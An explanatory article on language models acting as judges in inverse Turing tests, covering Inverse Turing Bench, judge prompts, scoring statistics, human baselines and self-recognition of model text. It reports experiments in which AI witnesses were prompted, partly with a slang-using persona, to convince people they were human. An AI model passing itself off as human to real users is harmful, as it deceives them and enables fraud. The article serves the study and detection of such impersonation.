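# Using language models to judge which of two chat transcripts contains an AI

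## What is the task, and where does it come from?

The task is a variant of the Turing test in which a language model reads two finished text chats and judges which one contains an AI system. In each chat, a person, called the interrogator, questions a chat partner, called the witness. The witness is human in one chat and an AI system in the other. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) presents a public benchmark built from 557 such pairs.

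The judge reads two chat transcripts, A and B, and must decide in which one the witness is human. In one sample pair, both chats open with the interrogator asking what the witness does in their free time. The first witness likes hiking and the beach, names a favourite trail and a favourite beach near San Diego, and orders a cheeseburger without tomato at In-N-Out. The second mostly plays League of Legends and Overwatch, hasn't heard of the YouTube channel the interrogator likes but might check it out, and recommends a taco place in Chula Vista.

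Hager and colleagues print this pair without saying which witness is the AI. Both witnesses write short, casual replies and seem to know the city. The second resembles the character the experimenters gave some of their AI witnesses, a young gamer who uses slang, but that description would also fit many of the San Diego undergraduates who served as human witnesses.

### Turing's game, with two witnesses or one

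The task derives from the imitation game, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. A human interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, and both try to persuade the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the human. Turing offered the game as a substitute for the question "can machines think?" *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* sets out the orthodox reading, which treats the game as a definition of thinking, so that a machine thinks if and only if its behaviour in the game matches a human being's.

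Turing left much of the procedure open. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, note that he suggested five minutes of conversation but did not specify who the players should be, how much they should know about one another or what they should stand to gain. In some passages of Turing's description, the man and the machine are both supposed to pretend to be women.

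Many recent experiments use a simpler two-party version, in which the interrogator talks to a single witness and then says "human" or "machine". Jones and Bergen give two reasons to expect the machine to pass more easily in this version. First, the interrogator has to compare the witness with a mental picture of how people chat, whereas the three-party game provides a real person for comparison. Second, the interrogator does not know how many of the witnesses are machines, and so can err by calling nearly all of them human. Interrogators made a similar error in the two-party experiment behind *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, where GPT-4o passed as human 77% of the time and real people 71% of the time. Three-party interrogators cannot call both witnesses human, because each time they choose the AI they reject a person. In earlier three-party tests with older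 language models, interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

### Watt's inverted test

In 1996 the cognitive scientist Stuart Watt proposed having the machine act as the judge in a Turing test. In his article, *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test*, Watt writes that people understand and predict one another with an evolved everyday faculty he calls naive psychology. This faculty also inclines them to see minds in things, so the outcome of a Turing test depends partly on the observer. Inverting the test is a way to study whether a machine attributes minds as people do.

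Watt's criterion for passing is that the machine judges as people do, including their mistakes, rather than that it judges accurately. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) quotes a line from Watt's article saying that the machine should show "the same regularities and anomalies in the ascription of mental states" as a person. It should be able to tell a human from a machine that human interrogators would catch, but not from another human or from a machine that passes the ordinary Turing test.

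Judging accurately differs from judging as people do when people judge badly. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, interrogators picked one version of GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person in 73% of games. A machine judge that made the same choices would pass Watt's test, though it would be right in only 27% of those games. A judge that identified GPT-4.5 every time would fail the test, because it would be responding to something that people miss. Inverse Turing Bench ranks its judges by accuracy, so a high rank is not evidence that a model judges as people do.

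Testing Watt's criterion requires comparing the model's verdicts with a person's pair by pair, because the two can have the same score and still disagree on many pairs. If each is right on 55% of pairs and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%, of the pairs, which is about how often two coin flips match.

Rathi and colleagues asked people to read finished transcripts of chats they had not taken part in. These displaced judges agreed with the original interrogator only 68% of the time. Rathi and colleagues argue that, with this much disagreement, it is unclear whether matching any particular person's verdicts is a meaningful standard. It may make more sense to compare a model with the proportion of people who call each witness human, which is well defined even when individuals disagree.

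Watt's doctoral thesis, *Seeing things as people* (1998), has a chapter on the inverted test and answers several objections to it. One is that a machine could fake the right behaviour. Watt agrees that a machine could easily fake being unable to tell humans from machines, but thinks that telling them apart as well as a human does would take much the same background knowledge as passing the ordinary Turing test. Another objection is that the inverted test is redundant, because a sufficiently searching Turing test would already show whether a machine understands minds. Watt accepts this in principle but doubts it in practice, because people ascribe mental states to almost anything and so may not be able to run such a searching test.

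The objection most relevant to language models is that a machine judging a copy of itself has a special kind of access, much as an interrogator could identify their own twin by asking about eye colour. Watt proposes choosing participants so that this cannot happen. Researchers testing language models have not always done this, and sometimes the overlap is part of what interests them. Rathi and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge chats in which most of the AI witnesses were also GPT-4o.

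Watt's machine replaces the human judge in a live test. The models on Inverse Turing Bench ask nothing and work from questions that somebody else chose, so they are in the position of displaced judges as well as inverted ones. (The similar name "reverse Turing test" often refers to the CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to screen out bots. There too, as *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* explains, a machine has the interrogator's role.)

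### The experiment that supplied the chats

The transcripts in Inverse Turing Bench come from Jones and Bergen's three-party study, which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in the journal *PNAS* in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness.

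The interrogator saw both chats side by side on a split screen designed to look like an ordinary messaging app. The interrogator wrote first, the players took turns, and no message could exceed 300 characters. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose the witness they believed to be human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The AI systems delayed their replies based on the length of the messages, so that speed would not give them away. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes, so a later judge has little text to go on.

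Four systems played the AI witness. ELIZA is a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are language models from OpenAI, and LLaMA-3.1-405B is one from Meta. All three language models received a basic prompt containing the rules of the game, some recent news and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. In about half of the games, GPT-4.5 or LLaMA also received a persona prompt to write as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen picked this persona because it performed best when they tried five prompts and seven models.

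The table shows how often interrogators took each system for the human.

| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

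The persona doubled GPT-4.5's rate. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, even though it was still instructed to pass as human. Jones and Bergen infer that the models could behave in a convincingly human way but could not easily work out for themselves what that involved.

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check whether the interrogators were simply guessing. Guessing would have given every system a score near 50%, but the interrogators rejected ELIZA about three times in four. Some of those who chose it found it too sarcastic or too rude to be an AI, so a verdict of "human" can depend as much on what the judge expects of machines as on what the judge expects of people. Jones and Bergen also attribute GPT-4.5's success against real people to the interrogators' expectations, saying that it came closer to their idea of a person. They add that the human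 witnesses might have done equally well if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old.

The interrogators' questions also limit what a later reader can find. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and probed opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They asked about knowledge and reasoning in only 12%. They were most often right when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, but few tried either. Jones and Bergen cannot tell whether these tricks worked or whether better interrogators happened to use them.

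Because five-minute games are short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games and 205 new Prolific participants. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. With the persona, GPT-5 passed as human in 59% of games and LLaMA in 56%, compared with 17% for ELIZA. Inverse Turing Bench uses only the five-minute chats.

### How to score a verdict

A *paired verdict* is a forced choice between two transcripts, exactly one of which has a human witness. A *single verdict* is a label, "human" or "AI", for one transcript seen alone. *Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are correct, and the *chance level* is the accuracy of guessing. A witness's *pass rate* is the share of verdicts in which that witness is judged human. Jones and Bergen's "win rate", the figure in the table, is a pass rate from paired verdicts.

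With paired verdicts, the judge is wrong each time the AI passes, so accuracy is 100% minus the AI's pass rate. GPT-4.5's 73% pass rate means that interrogators were right in 27% of those games. Chance is 50%, and a score well below that shows that the judge perceives a difference between the witnesses but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

For single verdicts, accuracy depends on two pass rates and on the mix of transcripts. If a share *h* of the transcripts have human witnesses, then

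accuracy = *h* × (human pass rate) + (1 − *h*) × (1 − AI pass rate).

In the two-party tests, judges took 71% of people and 77% of GPT-4o witnesses to be human. With equal numbers of each, their accuracy is 0.5 × 0.71 + 0.5 × 0.23, or 47%. An uneven mix can make a poor judge look good. In the live games that Rathi and colleagues studied, 395 of 616 witnesses were AI systems, so a judge who always answered "AI" would have been right 64% of the time. The actual interrogators also scored 64%. They recognised 71% of the humans and 60% of the AI systems, so they were not answering blindly, but their overall accuracy alone is not enough to show this.

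The judge has to label one transcript "human" and the other "AI", so a general tendency to prefer one label cannot bias its verdict on the pair, but a habit of choosing whichever transcript comes first still can.

### Who wants such a judge

The most obvious use is to catch impersonation. Hager and colleagues mention fraud, misinformation and astroturfing (faking public support). Benjamin Bergen, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, mentions bots that might persuade people to reveal their social security numbers or vote for a party. Hager and colleagues also expect AI agents acting on someone's behalf to need to detect AI themselves, as more of the parties they deal with are machines.

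Developers of user simulators, models that write what a human user would write, could use a judge to find where their imitation falls short. So could researchers who test AI systems in staged conversations and want the transcripts to look like real use. Both groups, like people trying to detect fraud, would mostly want the judge to be as accurate as possible. Watt's criterion is the right one for someone who wants to predict whether a chatbot will fool the public, because they need a judge that mistakes the chatbot for a human when the public would.

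## How is a language model asked for a verdict?

The prompt for a language model judge contains instructions, one or two transcripts, and a description of the answer the model must return. That answer can range from one letter to dozens of ratings.

### A choice between two transcripts

Hager and colleagues exclude chats of fewer than 50 words. They give the judge a pair of chats labelled Transcript A and Transcript B, in which "I" marks the interrogator's messages and "W" the witness's. They tell the judge that exactly one witness is human, and that it should ignore the interrogator and look only at the witness. They also warn that the AI is "highly advanced", so the differences "may be very subtle".

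The judge must answer A or B, with no reasoning or other text. The answer goes inside a short piece of JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. The prompt contains no solved examples and no hints about how to recognize an AI.

The sample pair from the benchmark, described in the previous section, shows how little evidence the judge may have. The witness who likes hiking and orders a cheeseburger writes 33 words in five messages, and the witness who plays video games and recommends the taco place writes 44 words in seven. The gamer uses "fr" and "ngl", the two examples of slang in the persona prompt that some of the AI witnesses received. But that prompt also tells the witness to leave out apostrophes that stand for missing letters and to keep most replies under five words. The gamer writes "haven't" and "what's", and only one of the seven replies is that short. The judge is not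 told the persona's rules, and even someone who knew them could argue that the gamer is either the AI or the human.

Other researchers can add their own judges to the benchmark's public ranking. They run a judge on the pairs and submit its answers, according to roc-hci's *Turing Test Judge Benchmark*, the dataset's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hager and colleagues include their prompt in the starter code, but entrants don't have to use that code. Two entries may therefore differ in their prompts as well as their models.

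### A label, a confidence and a reason

In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, which predates the study in the previous section, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge one transcript at a time. They drew 500 transcripts from an older two-party Turing test, half with human witnesses and half with AI. In the prompt, they told the models only that the witness was human in some conversations and an AI in others, so the models, like interrogators in a two-party test, did not know the proportions.

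The model must first give a verdict of "Human" or "AI", then a confidence from 0 (a total guess) to 100 (totally sure), and then a reason of at most 300 characters. The confidence score makes it possible to check whether verdicts given with higher confidence are right more often.

The order matters because a language model writes from left to right, and each word depends only on what came before it. A reason that follows the verdict cannot have helped the model reach it, and may be only a plausible defence of it. Rathi and colleagues gave their human readers almost the same instructions, followed by a practice round, and also asked them for their confidence and a reason. This makes it easier to compare the human judges with the models.

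*BotChat* (2023), a test of how well chatbots can write long dialogues, uses a more specific form of single verdict. The judge decides whether a chatbot took part in the dialogue and, if so, gives the number of the first message it identifies as written by a chatbot. It explains its judgment in either case. *DialogueForge* (2025) reuses this method for conversations between users and chatbots. The choice of message can be partly checked in *BotChat* because the first two messages of every dialogue come from real people. A judge that picks either of them is wrong about the message, even if it is right that a chatbot took part.

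### A seven-point comparison

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train user simulators to write a particular person's next message. Their method, Turing-RL, uses a language model judge to rate how well each attempt passes for that person's own writing. The judge therefore has to decide which message this person wrote, a narrower question than which message is human.

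The judge reads two to six of the person's earlier conversations or discussion threads, then the current conversation, then two candidate replies in random order, one real and one from the simulator. A program also flags any run of five words that a candidate has copied from the earlier material.

The judge then scores each reply from 0 to 1 on three criteria: whether it responds to a sensible point in the conversation (target), whether it does something this person would plausibly want to do (goal), and whether it matches their style and usual length (style). It also gives four penalties from 0 to 1, for copying, for speaking in the wrong role or to the wrong person, for attacking a claim that nobody made, and for sounding like an AI assistant. Each reply's score is

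score = target + goal + style − 3 × (average penalty),

with a minimum of zero. The judge subtracts A's score from B's and converts the gap to a rating from 1, "definitely A", to 7, "definitely B". A gap smaller than 0.25 in either direction gives a 4, which means "cannot tell".

In one example, a user has asked where rain comes from, and the assistant has explained and offered to say more about the water cycle. Reply A is "is it safe to drink the rain" and reply B is "What is the water cycle?" The judge gives A 0.9 for target, 0.9 for goal and 1.0 for style, a total of 2.8. B gets 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, a total of 2.0. There are no penalties, so the gap is −0.8 and the rating is 3, "more likely A than B". B follows more directly from the assistant's offer, but the judge preferred A for its style, on the grounds that the user consistently writes in lower case and often leaves out question marks.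 A was the real reply, so the judge was right, but its reason was partly mistaken, because four of the user's six earlier messages begin with a capital letter and five end with a question mark.

Wang and colleagues also give the judge a list of signs of AI writing, including step-by-step plans, generic reassurance, the phrase "You're absolutely right", and too many dashes, semicolons or emojis. The verdict therefore depends partly on how well the researchers chose these signs. Hager and colleagues provide no such list, so the judge has to rely on what it already associates with AI writing.

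### Ratings that a formula combines

The main design in *HAL* (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026) asks for ratings instead of a verdict. The judge reads one transcript and rates how well each of 32 statements describes the witness, from 1 (mostly absent) to 5 (conclusively present). The statements include "Uses lowercase texting style" and "Adds small personal emotions or judgments". The judge must ignore the interrogator, choose a lower rating when in doubt, and return only the numbers.

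Hasan and colleagues got the statements from GPT-5. They gave it the same 557 pairs that Inverse Turing Bench uses and asked it to say which witness was human and to write three to five general statements about what had revealed the human. This produced 2,735 statements. They grouped these by similarity into 53 clusters, which a language model then condensed to 32. The total is close to the maximum of five statements per pair, so it must include reasons GPT-5 gave for wrong verdicts as well as right ones.

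The verdict comes from a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several numbers into a probability. If *a*₁ to *a*₃₂ are the ratings, the probability that the witness is human is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*a*₁ + … + *w*₃₂*a*₃₂)).

Hasan and colleagues fitted the weights *w* and the constant *b* to transcripts for which they knew whether the witness was human or AI. In a shorter version with 16 statements, "Keeps replies brief and casual without over-explaining" has the largest weight, 1.37. One extra point on that statement multiplies the odds that the witness is human by about four, if the other ratings stay the same. Because the formula was fitted using correct answers, its results are not directly comparable with those of a judge that was given none.

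Short chats are hard to rate with this design because many traits never get a chance to appear. For example, one statement is "Admits not knowing and asks to learn instead of inventing details." The gamer in the sample pair does this when the interrogator mentions an unfamiliar YouTube channel, but the interrogator never asks the hiker about anything similar. The instructions allow a 3 for a trait that is not relevant but also tell the judge to rate low if it has any reason to, so the hiker could lose points for something the interrogator did not ask.

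### Choices that researchers have tested

The choice of judge model can reverse the result. *MirrorBench* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows a judge two conversations with an AI assistant, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and asks which user sounds more human. When GPT-4o simulated the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet rated it about level with the real users or below them, while GPT-5 and GPT-4o rated it above them. Hathidara and colleagues suggest that judges may favour text from their own family of models. Repeating the test with five random seeds, which vary the chance element, barely changed the scores when Claude 4 Sonnet was the judge.

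Rathi and colleagues tested whether it matters that the judge sees each transcript in isolation. They showed GPT-4 a series of 50 transcripts in one running conversation, so that it could look back at the earlier transcripts and at its own verdicts, confidence ratings and reasons. It never learned whether it had been right. A series lets the judge compare witnesses and notice when the same AI character returns, but it may also lead the judge to repeat an early mistake. The human readers had judged 50 transcripts in a row too, so the series matched their situation more closely. (The results come later, with the comparison of single and paired verdicts.)

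Many recent models can reason in text before their visible answer, so a judge may reason at length even when the prompt allows only a letter. Hager and colleagues varied how much some models reasoned before answering, and the effect differed between models.

They also compared full chats with the witness's messages alone, but only for GPTZero, a commercial statistical detector. The language models always received the full chat with an instruction to ignore the interrogator. Removing the interrogator's messages could well affect the two kinds of judge differently, since a detector measures patterns in the words while a language model can use a question to make sense of the reply. In the sample pair, "windansea" means little without the interrogator's question about beaches. The gamer says of the YouTube channel "haven't heard of him", and only the interrogator's next message shows that the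 channel belongs to a group. It is also unclear how fully a model can ignore part of a chat when instructed to.

### Choices that these studies leave untested

None of these studies compares a forced choice with permission to abstain while keeping everything else the same. Suppose a judge knows the answer to 40 pairs out of 100 and has no idea about the other 60. If it has to guess, it will get about 70 right. If it may abstain and the researchers drop the abstentions, it gets 40 out of 40, although it is no better at the task. Counting each abstention as half a correct answer, as MirrorBench does with ties, brings the score back to 70.

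Wang and colleagues made their human judges choose one of the two replies but let the language model answer "cannot tell", and they left those ratings out when comparing the model with the people. Only the model could avoid its hardest cases, which may have made it look better than it was.

The studies also differ in whether the judge gives its reasons before or after its verdict. Wang and colleagues have the judge explain and score each reply before it gives a rating, while Rathi and colleagues ask for the verdict first. Explaining first could help by making the judge look at details, or hurt by making it rely on whatever is easiest to put into words. Neither study tried both orders. The related experiments on reasoning effort vary how much a model reasons, not when it has to state its reasons.

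Most of these researchers place the human transcript at random. In Inverse Turing Bench, it is Transcript A in 274 pairs and Transcript B in 283, so a judge gains almost nothing by always choosing the same letter. Position bias can still distort individual verdicts, and the only way to detect this is to show the judge the same pair in both orders. BotChat does this when it compares two chatbots' dialogues, and counts both verdicts. Hager and colleagues do not report testing both orders.

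They do not report the judges' temperature either. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. If a model gives "A" a probability of 60% and "B" 40%, it will always answer "A" at a temperature of 0, but at a temperature of 1 it will answer "B" four times in ten. A single run at a high temperature can therefore hide a weak but correct preference. By default, Hathidara and colleagues ask for each paired verdict three times, randomize the order of the transcripts each time, and average the results.

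The warning about subtle differences is another untested choice. It could make a judge more careful, or lead it to discount an obvious clue. It is also misleading for 61 of the 557 pairs in Inverse Turing Bench, because the AI witness in those pairs is ELIZA.

Hasan and colleagues used the same 557 pairs, and their request for a verdict and statements is in effect a second paired prompt. The judge must give its reasons after its verdict, and it may return an error message if the chats contain too little to analyse. The two studies share no judge model, so a difference between their scores could come from the wording, the models or both.

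## How accurate are the judges on pairs, and how do they compare with people?

The best language models on Inverse Turing Bench pick out the human in more than three pairs out of four. The people who questioned the same witnesses live did so in just over half. Of the twelve language models Hager and colleagues tested, six score between these two levels and four score below 50%.

All twelve judged the same 557 pairs left after the filter on short chats, and did so zero-shot, meaning without solved examples. Where Hager and colleagues tried several levels of reasoning, the table shows the highest-scoring one. The last column is a 95% interval, which accounts for chance in which pairs ended up in the benchmark.

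| Judge | Developer | Pairs correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 434 | 77.9% | 74–81% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 423 | 75.9% | 72–79% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 380 | 68.2% | 64–72% |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 377 | 67.7% | 64–72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 352 | 63.2% | 59–67% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 335 | 60.1% | 56–64% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 320 | 57.5% | 53–62% |
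| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI | 307 | 55.1% | 51–59% |
| Human interrogators | – | 304 | 54.6% | 50–59% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 269 | 48.3% | 44–52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 262 | 47.0% | 43–51% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | Alibaba | 254 | 45.6% | 41–50% |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 222 | 39.9% | 36–44% |

Newer models generally do better than older ones, and large models do better than small ones. GPTZero, the commercial detector, beats them all with 89%. The results don't include any Google models or newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, so today's best language model may well do better than 78%.

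### Could luck explain the differences?

A judge would score somewhat differently on another 557 pairs of the same kind. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

where *p* is the judge's accuracy and *n* is the number of pairs. For a judge who guesses, this is √(0.25 / 557), or 2.1 percentage points, and about 95% of guessers would score between 46% and 54%. GPT-4 is inside that range. The human interrogators are just above it, so they probably did slightly better than guessing.

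Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.5 by 11 pairs, or 2.0 points. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the standard error of that gap would be 2.5 points, and luck could easily account for it. Because both models judged the same pairs, a sharper comparison is possible. McNemar's test ignores the pairs on which both judges were right or both were wrong. If the first judge alone was right on *b* pairs and the second alone on *c* pairs, then

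*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*),

and a value above 1.96 would be unusual for two equally good judges. Here *b* − *c* is 11, so the gap would count as significant only if the models disagreed on about 30 pairs or fewer. Each model was wrong on more than 120 pairs, and nearly all of these would have to be the same ones. The published totals do not show how often the two disagreed. Until someone compares their verdicts pair by pair, it is safest to treat them as tied.

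Opus 4.6 judged 130 more pairs correctly than the human interrogators did, a difference too large to be luck, whichever pairs they disagreed on. Sonnet 4.6 judged 48 more correctly than they did and is probably better too. Opus 4.1, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4-mini scored too close to the humans for a firm conclusion.

These margins apply only to new pairs with the same mix of witnesses. The AI witness had the persona prompt in 271 of the 557 pairs, and Opus 4.6 scores 59% on those and 96% on the rest. A different share of persona witnesses could therefore change Opus 4.6's score by much more than the standard error.

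### Scores below 50%

GPT-3.5's score is 4.8 standard errors below chance. Hager and colleagues report a p-value above 0.999 for it, but their test measures only whether a judge is better than guessing, so the high p-value doesn't mean the score is close to chance. A judge that was guessing would score at least this far from 50%, in either direction, about twice in a million tries.

A judge that ignored the chats would be very unlikely to score this low, since always giving the same letter would score close to 50%. GPT-3.5 apparently detects a real difference between the witnesses but uses it to pick the wrong one. Reversing all its verdicts would give 335 correct pairs, as many as Opus 4.1 got. That would not make GPT-3.5 a useful judge, because nobody could know to reverse its verdicts without already having the correct answers, and the reversal might lower its accuracy with different witnesses.

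Invalid answers could also explain a score of about 40%. An old model may sometimes fail to return a usable A or B, and Hager and colleagues do not say how they counted such answers. If they counted them as wrong, a judge that gave no valid answer on a fifth of the pairs and guessed on the others would score about 40%. The published results do not rule this out, but a count of the invalid answers would settle it.

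Qwen 3.6 and the reasoning version of Haiku 4.5, which scored 44.9%, are each a little more than two standard errors below chance. The evidence that they systematically pick the wrong chat is much weaker, because one or two of the benchmark's 23 language model results could be that low by luck.

### Does more reasoning help?

Hager and colleagues ran nine of the models at more than one level of reasoning. This table compares the lowest and highest levels they tried.

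| Judge | Least reasoning | Most reasoning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 63.0% | 67.7% | +4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.5% | 68.2% | +3.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 51.5% | 55.1% | +3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 58.0% | 60.1% | +2.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.3% | 57.5% | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.9% | 75.9% | +1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 77.9% | +0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.0% | 44.9% | −2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.2% | 58.3% | −4.8 |

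Seven of the nine models improved with more reasoning, but the average gain was only 1.2 points. If reasoning made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still happen 18% of the time. The lowest reasoning level is "low" for the OpenAI models and no reasoning at all for the others, so the levels are not equivalent.

Opus 4.6 judged only two more of the 557 pairs correctly with maximum reasoning. It scored 75.8% at the low setting, which is lower than at either of the other two settings. This suggests that differences of a couple of points between settings are mostly noise.

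Sonnet 4.6's drop is harder to attribute to chance. The model got 352 pairs right both without reasoning and at the low setting, and 325 at the maximum. By McNemar's test, a drop of 27 pairs is significant if the two settings disagreed on fewer than about 190 pairs. Two settings of the same model would probably disagree on fewer than that, so the drop may well be real. But it is also the largest of nine changes, and the largest of several changes tends to shrink when the comparison is repeated. Several runs at each setting would show how much of the drop remains.

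Hager and colleagues conclude that more reasoning usually helps, and that the exceptions suggest the task requires more than general intelligence. The first claim seems fair for OpenAI's models, since all four improved. For Anthropic's models, the choice of model matters far more than the amount of reasoning. Opus 4.6 without reasoning beats Sonnet 4.6 at its best reasoning setting by 14 points.

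### The people in the comparison

The human score comes from the original interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiment, who had to keep two chats going under time pressure. The models read the finished transcripts with no time limit but, unlike the interrogators, couldn't follow up on a suspicious answer.

It is unclear which side this favours. In an early experiment, Rathi and colleagues found that people who read finished transcripts were less accurate than live interrogators, but in a later one, Jones, Rathi and Bergen found the two groups about equally accurate. The closest comparison with the models would be people reading the same 557 pairs, which Hager and colleagues did not test.

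The filter on short chats hardly changed the human result. In the full set of 1,023 games, interrogators were right 544 times (53.2%). By Jones and Bergen's totals, the undergraduates were right in 272 of 447 games (61%) and the Prolific workers in 272 of 576 (47%). The two groups faced nearly the same mix of AI witnesses, and the 14-point gap is more than four standard errors. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students did better because they had more in common with their human witnesses and could check whether someone knew the current slang or the lunch places on campus.

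The single figure of 54.6% is therefore a poor measure of how well people can do in general. A benchmark built only from the students' games would have given the models a higher human score to beat, though Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 would probably still have beaten it.

More time did not raise human accuracy much, if at all. When games lasted 15 minutes, interrogators were right in 207 of 396 (52%), though that version used a different set of AI witnesses. Age, knowledge of language models and frequent use of chatbots did not consistently predict who did well. Jones and Bergen suggest testing experts, rewarding correct answers and letting people practise with feedback, any of which might produce a stronger human baseline.

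More recently, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party Turing test in Finnish with no time limit and with ChatGPT 5.2 as the AI witness. In each round, interrogators sent a question to both witnesses, saw the two answers together, and chose which one they thought was human. After at least three rounds, they gave a final verdict on the whole conversation. Games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes.

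In Segersven and Henttonen's experiment, 17 of the interrogators' 36 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, meaning that they had the lowest confidence rating. The verdicts after single rounds were no better, with 66 right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided. Before the experiment, Segersven and Henttonen had recorded a prediction that the interrogators would do better than chance, because Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written standard. A common mistake was to trust colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human.

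The model had help from a persona prompt, which it wrote itself from a description of the experiment, and from software that told it how long the human's answer was so that it could match the length. The sample is also small. If each undecided verdict counts as half right, the interrogators scored 51%, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 68%. That interval includes both chance (50%) and the 61% that Jones and Bergen's students scored. The result suggests that unlimited time does not make the task easy, but it is too imprecise to show that people could not tell the model from the human.

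People outperformed models in *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test with spoken dialogues. Nine AI judges were right 45% of the time on average, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%, while people reached 73%. Several of the models called most of the dialogues human. A model that judges written chats well may be a poor judge of speech, but sound was not the only difference from Inverse Turing Bench, since these judges also had to label each dialogue separately.

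### Newer judges, older witnesses

The best judges are newer than the witnesses. The latest news item in the AI witnesses' prompt is dated 12 March 2025, while GPT-5.4 was released on 5 March 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks models. By then the internet contained a lot of text from GPT-4o and the other witness models. Hager and colleagues say that the judges may have learned from such text during training, which would give them an advantage they would not have against a new chatbot.

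Exposure alone does not make a judge accurate, though. Haiku 4.5, Qwen 3.6 and GPT-5.4-mini all came out after the witness models, yet they score close to chance or below it. The two oldest judges, versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023, predate all three language models among the witnesses and do badly, which fits the exposure theory. But they are also among the weakest models in the table in most other respects, so their scores can't be used to separate the effect of exposure from that of ability.

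Jones and Bergen put the anonymised transcripts and full prompts online, so judges trained afterwards could also have had the chats in their training data. But Opus 4.6 gets 41% of pairs with persona witnesses wrong, and it should do about as well on these as on the others if it had memorised which witnesses were AI. Large-scale memorisation is therefore unlikely, although the model could still have learned roughly what such experiments look like.

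### Judging text from the same family

The AI witness is an OpenAI model in 285 of the 557 pairs (about half), Meta's LLaMA in 211 and ELIZA in 61. None of the witnesses is an Anthropic model, yet Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored well, so a judge does not need witnesses from its own developer to do so. It is less clear whether the OpenAI witnesses made the task easier or harder for GPT-5.5, which is also an OpenAI model.

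A judge may recognise its own model family's writing habits, or it may treat those habits as normal and mistake the text for human writing. The second possibility would fit Hathidara and colleagues' test of simulated users, in which only the OpenAI judges rated GPT-4o's imitations above real users.

Studies in which models label texts as human or AI give mixed results on whether models are better at detecting their own text. In *I know myself better, but not really greatly* (2025), six models were generally better at detecting text from their own series than text from other families. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) covers newer models and finds no general advantage for a model's own text. Four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.7, detected their own text significantly better than text from other models of the same generation, but DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 3.1 Pro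 Preview and GLM-5.1 were significantly worse at detecting their own.

Llama might score higher on its own text than on other text because its text is easy for every model to detect, even if it isn't especially good at recognizing its own writing. To rule this out, researchers also need to know how well the other models detect Llama's text.

Easy texts cause a different problem, because they leave almost no room for a family effect to appear. In *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?* (2025), which used texts from computing education, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini recognised at least 92% of ordinary AI answers, whichever model had written them. On another set of 25 texts, GPT-4 got every one wrong.

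Researchers have also asked models whether they wrote a text themselves. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models each write 100 short and 100 longer texts, then had all ten judge every text. When asked to choose the writer from a list of the ten, the models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, while guessing would give 10%. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. The models' reasoning often linked good writing with famous names. In one case, a model ruled out GPT-5, saying OpenAI had not released it yet.

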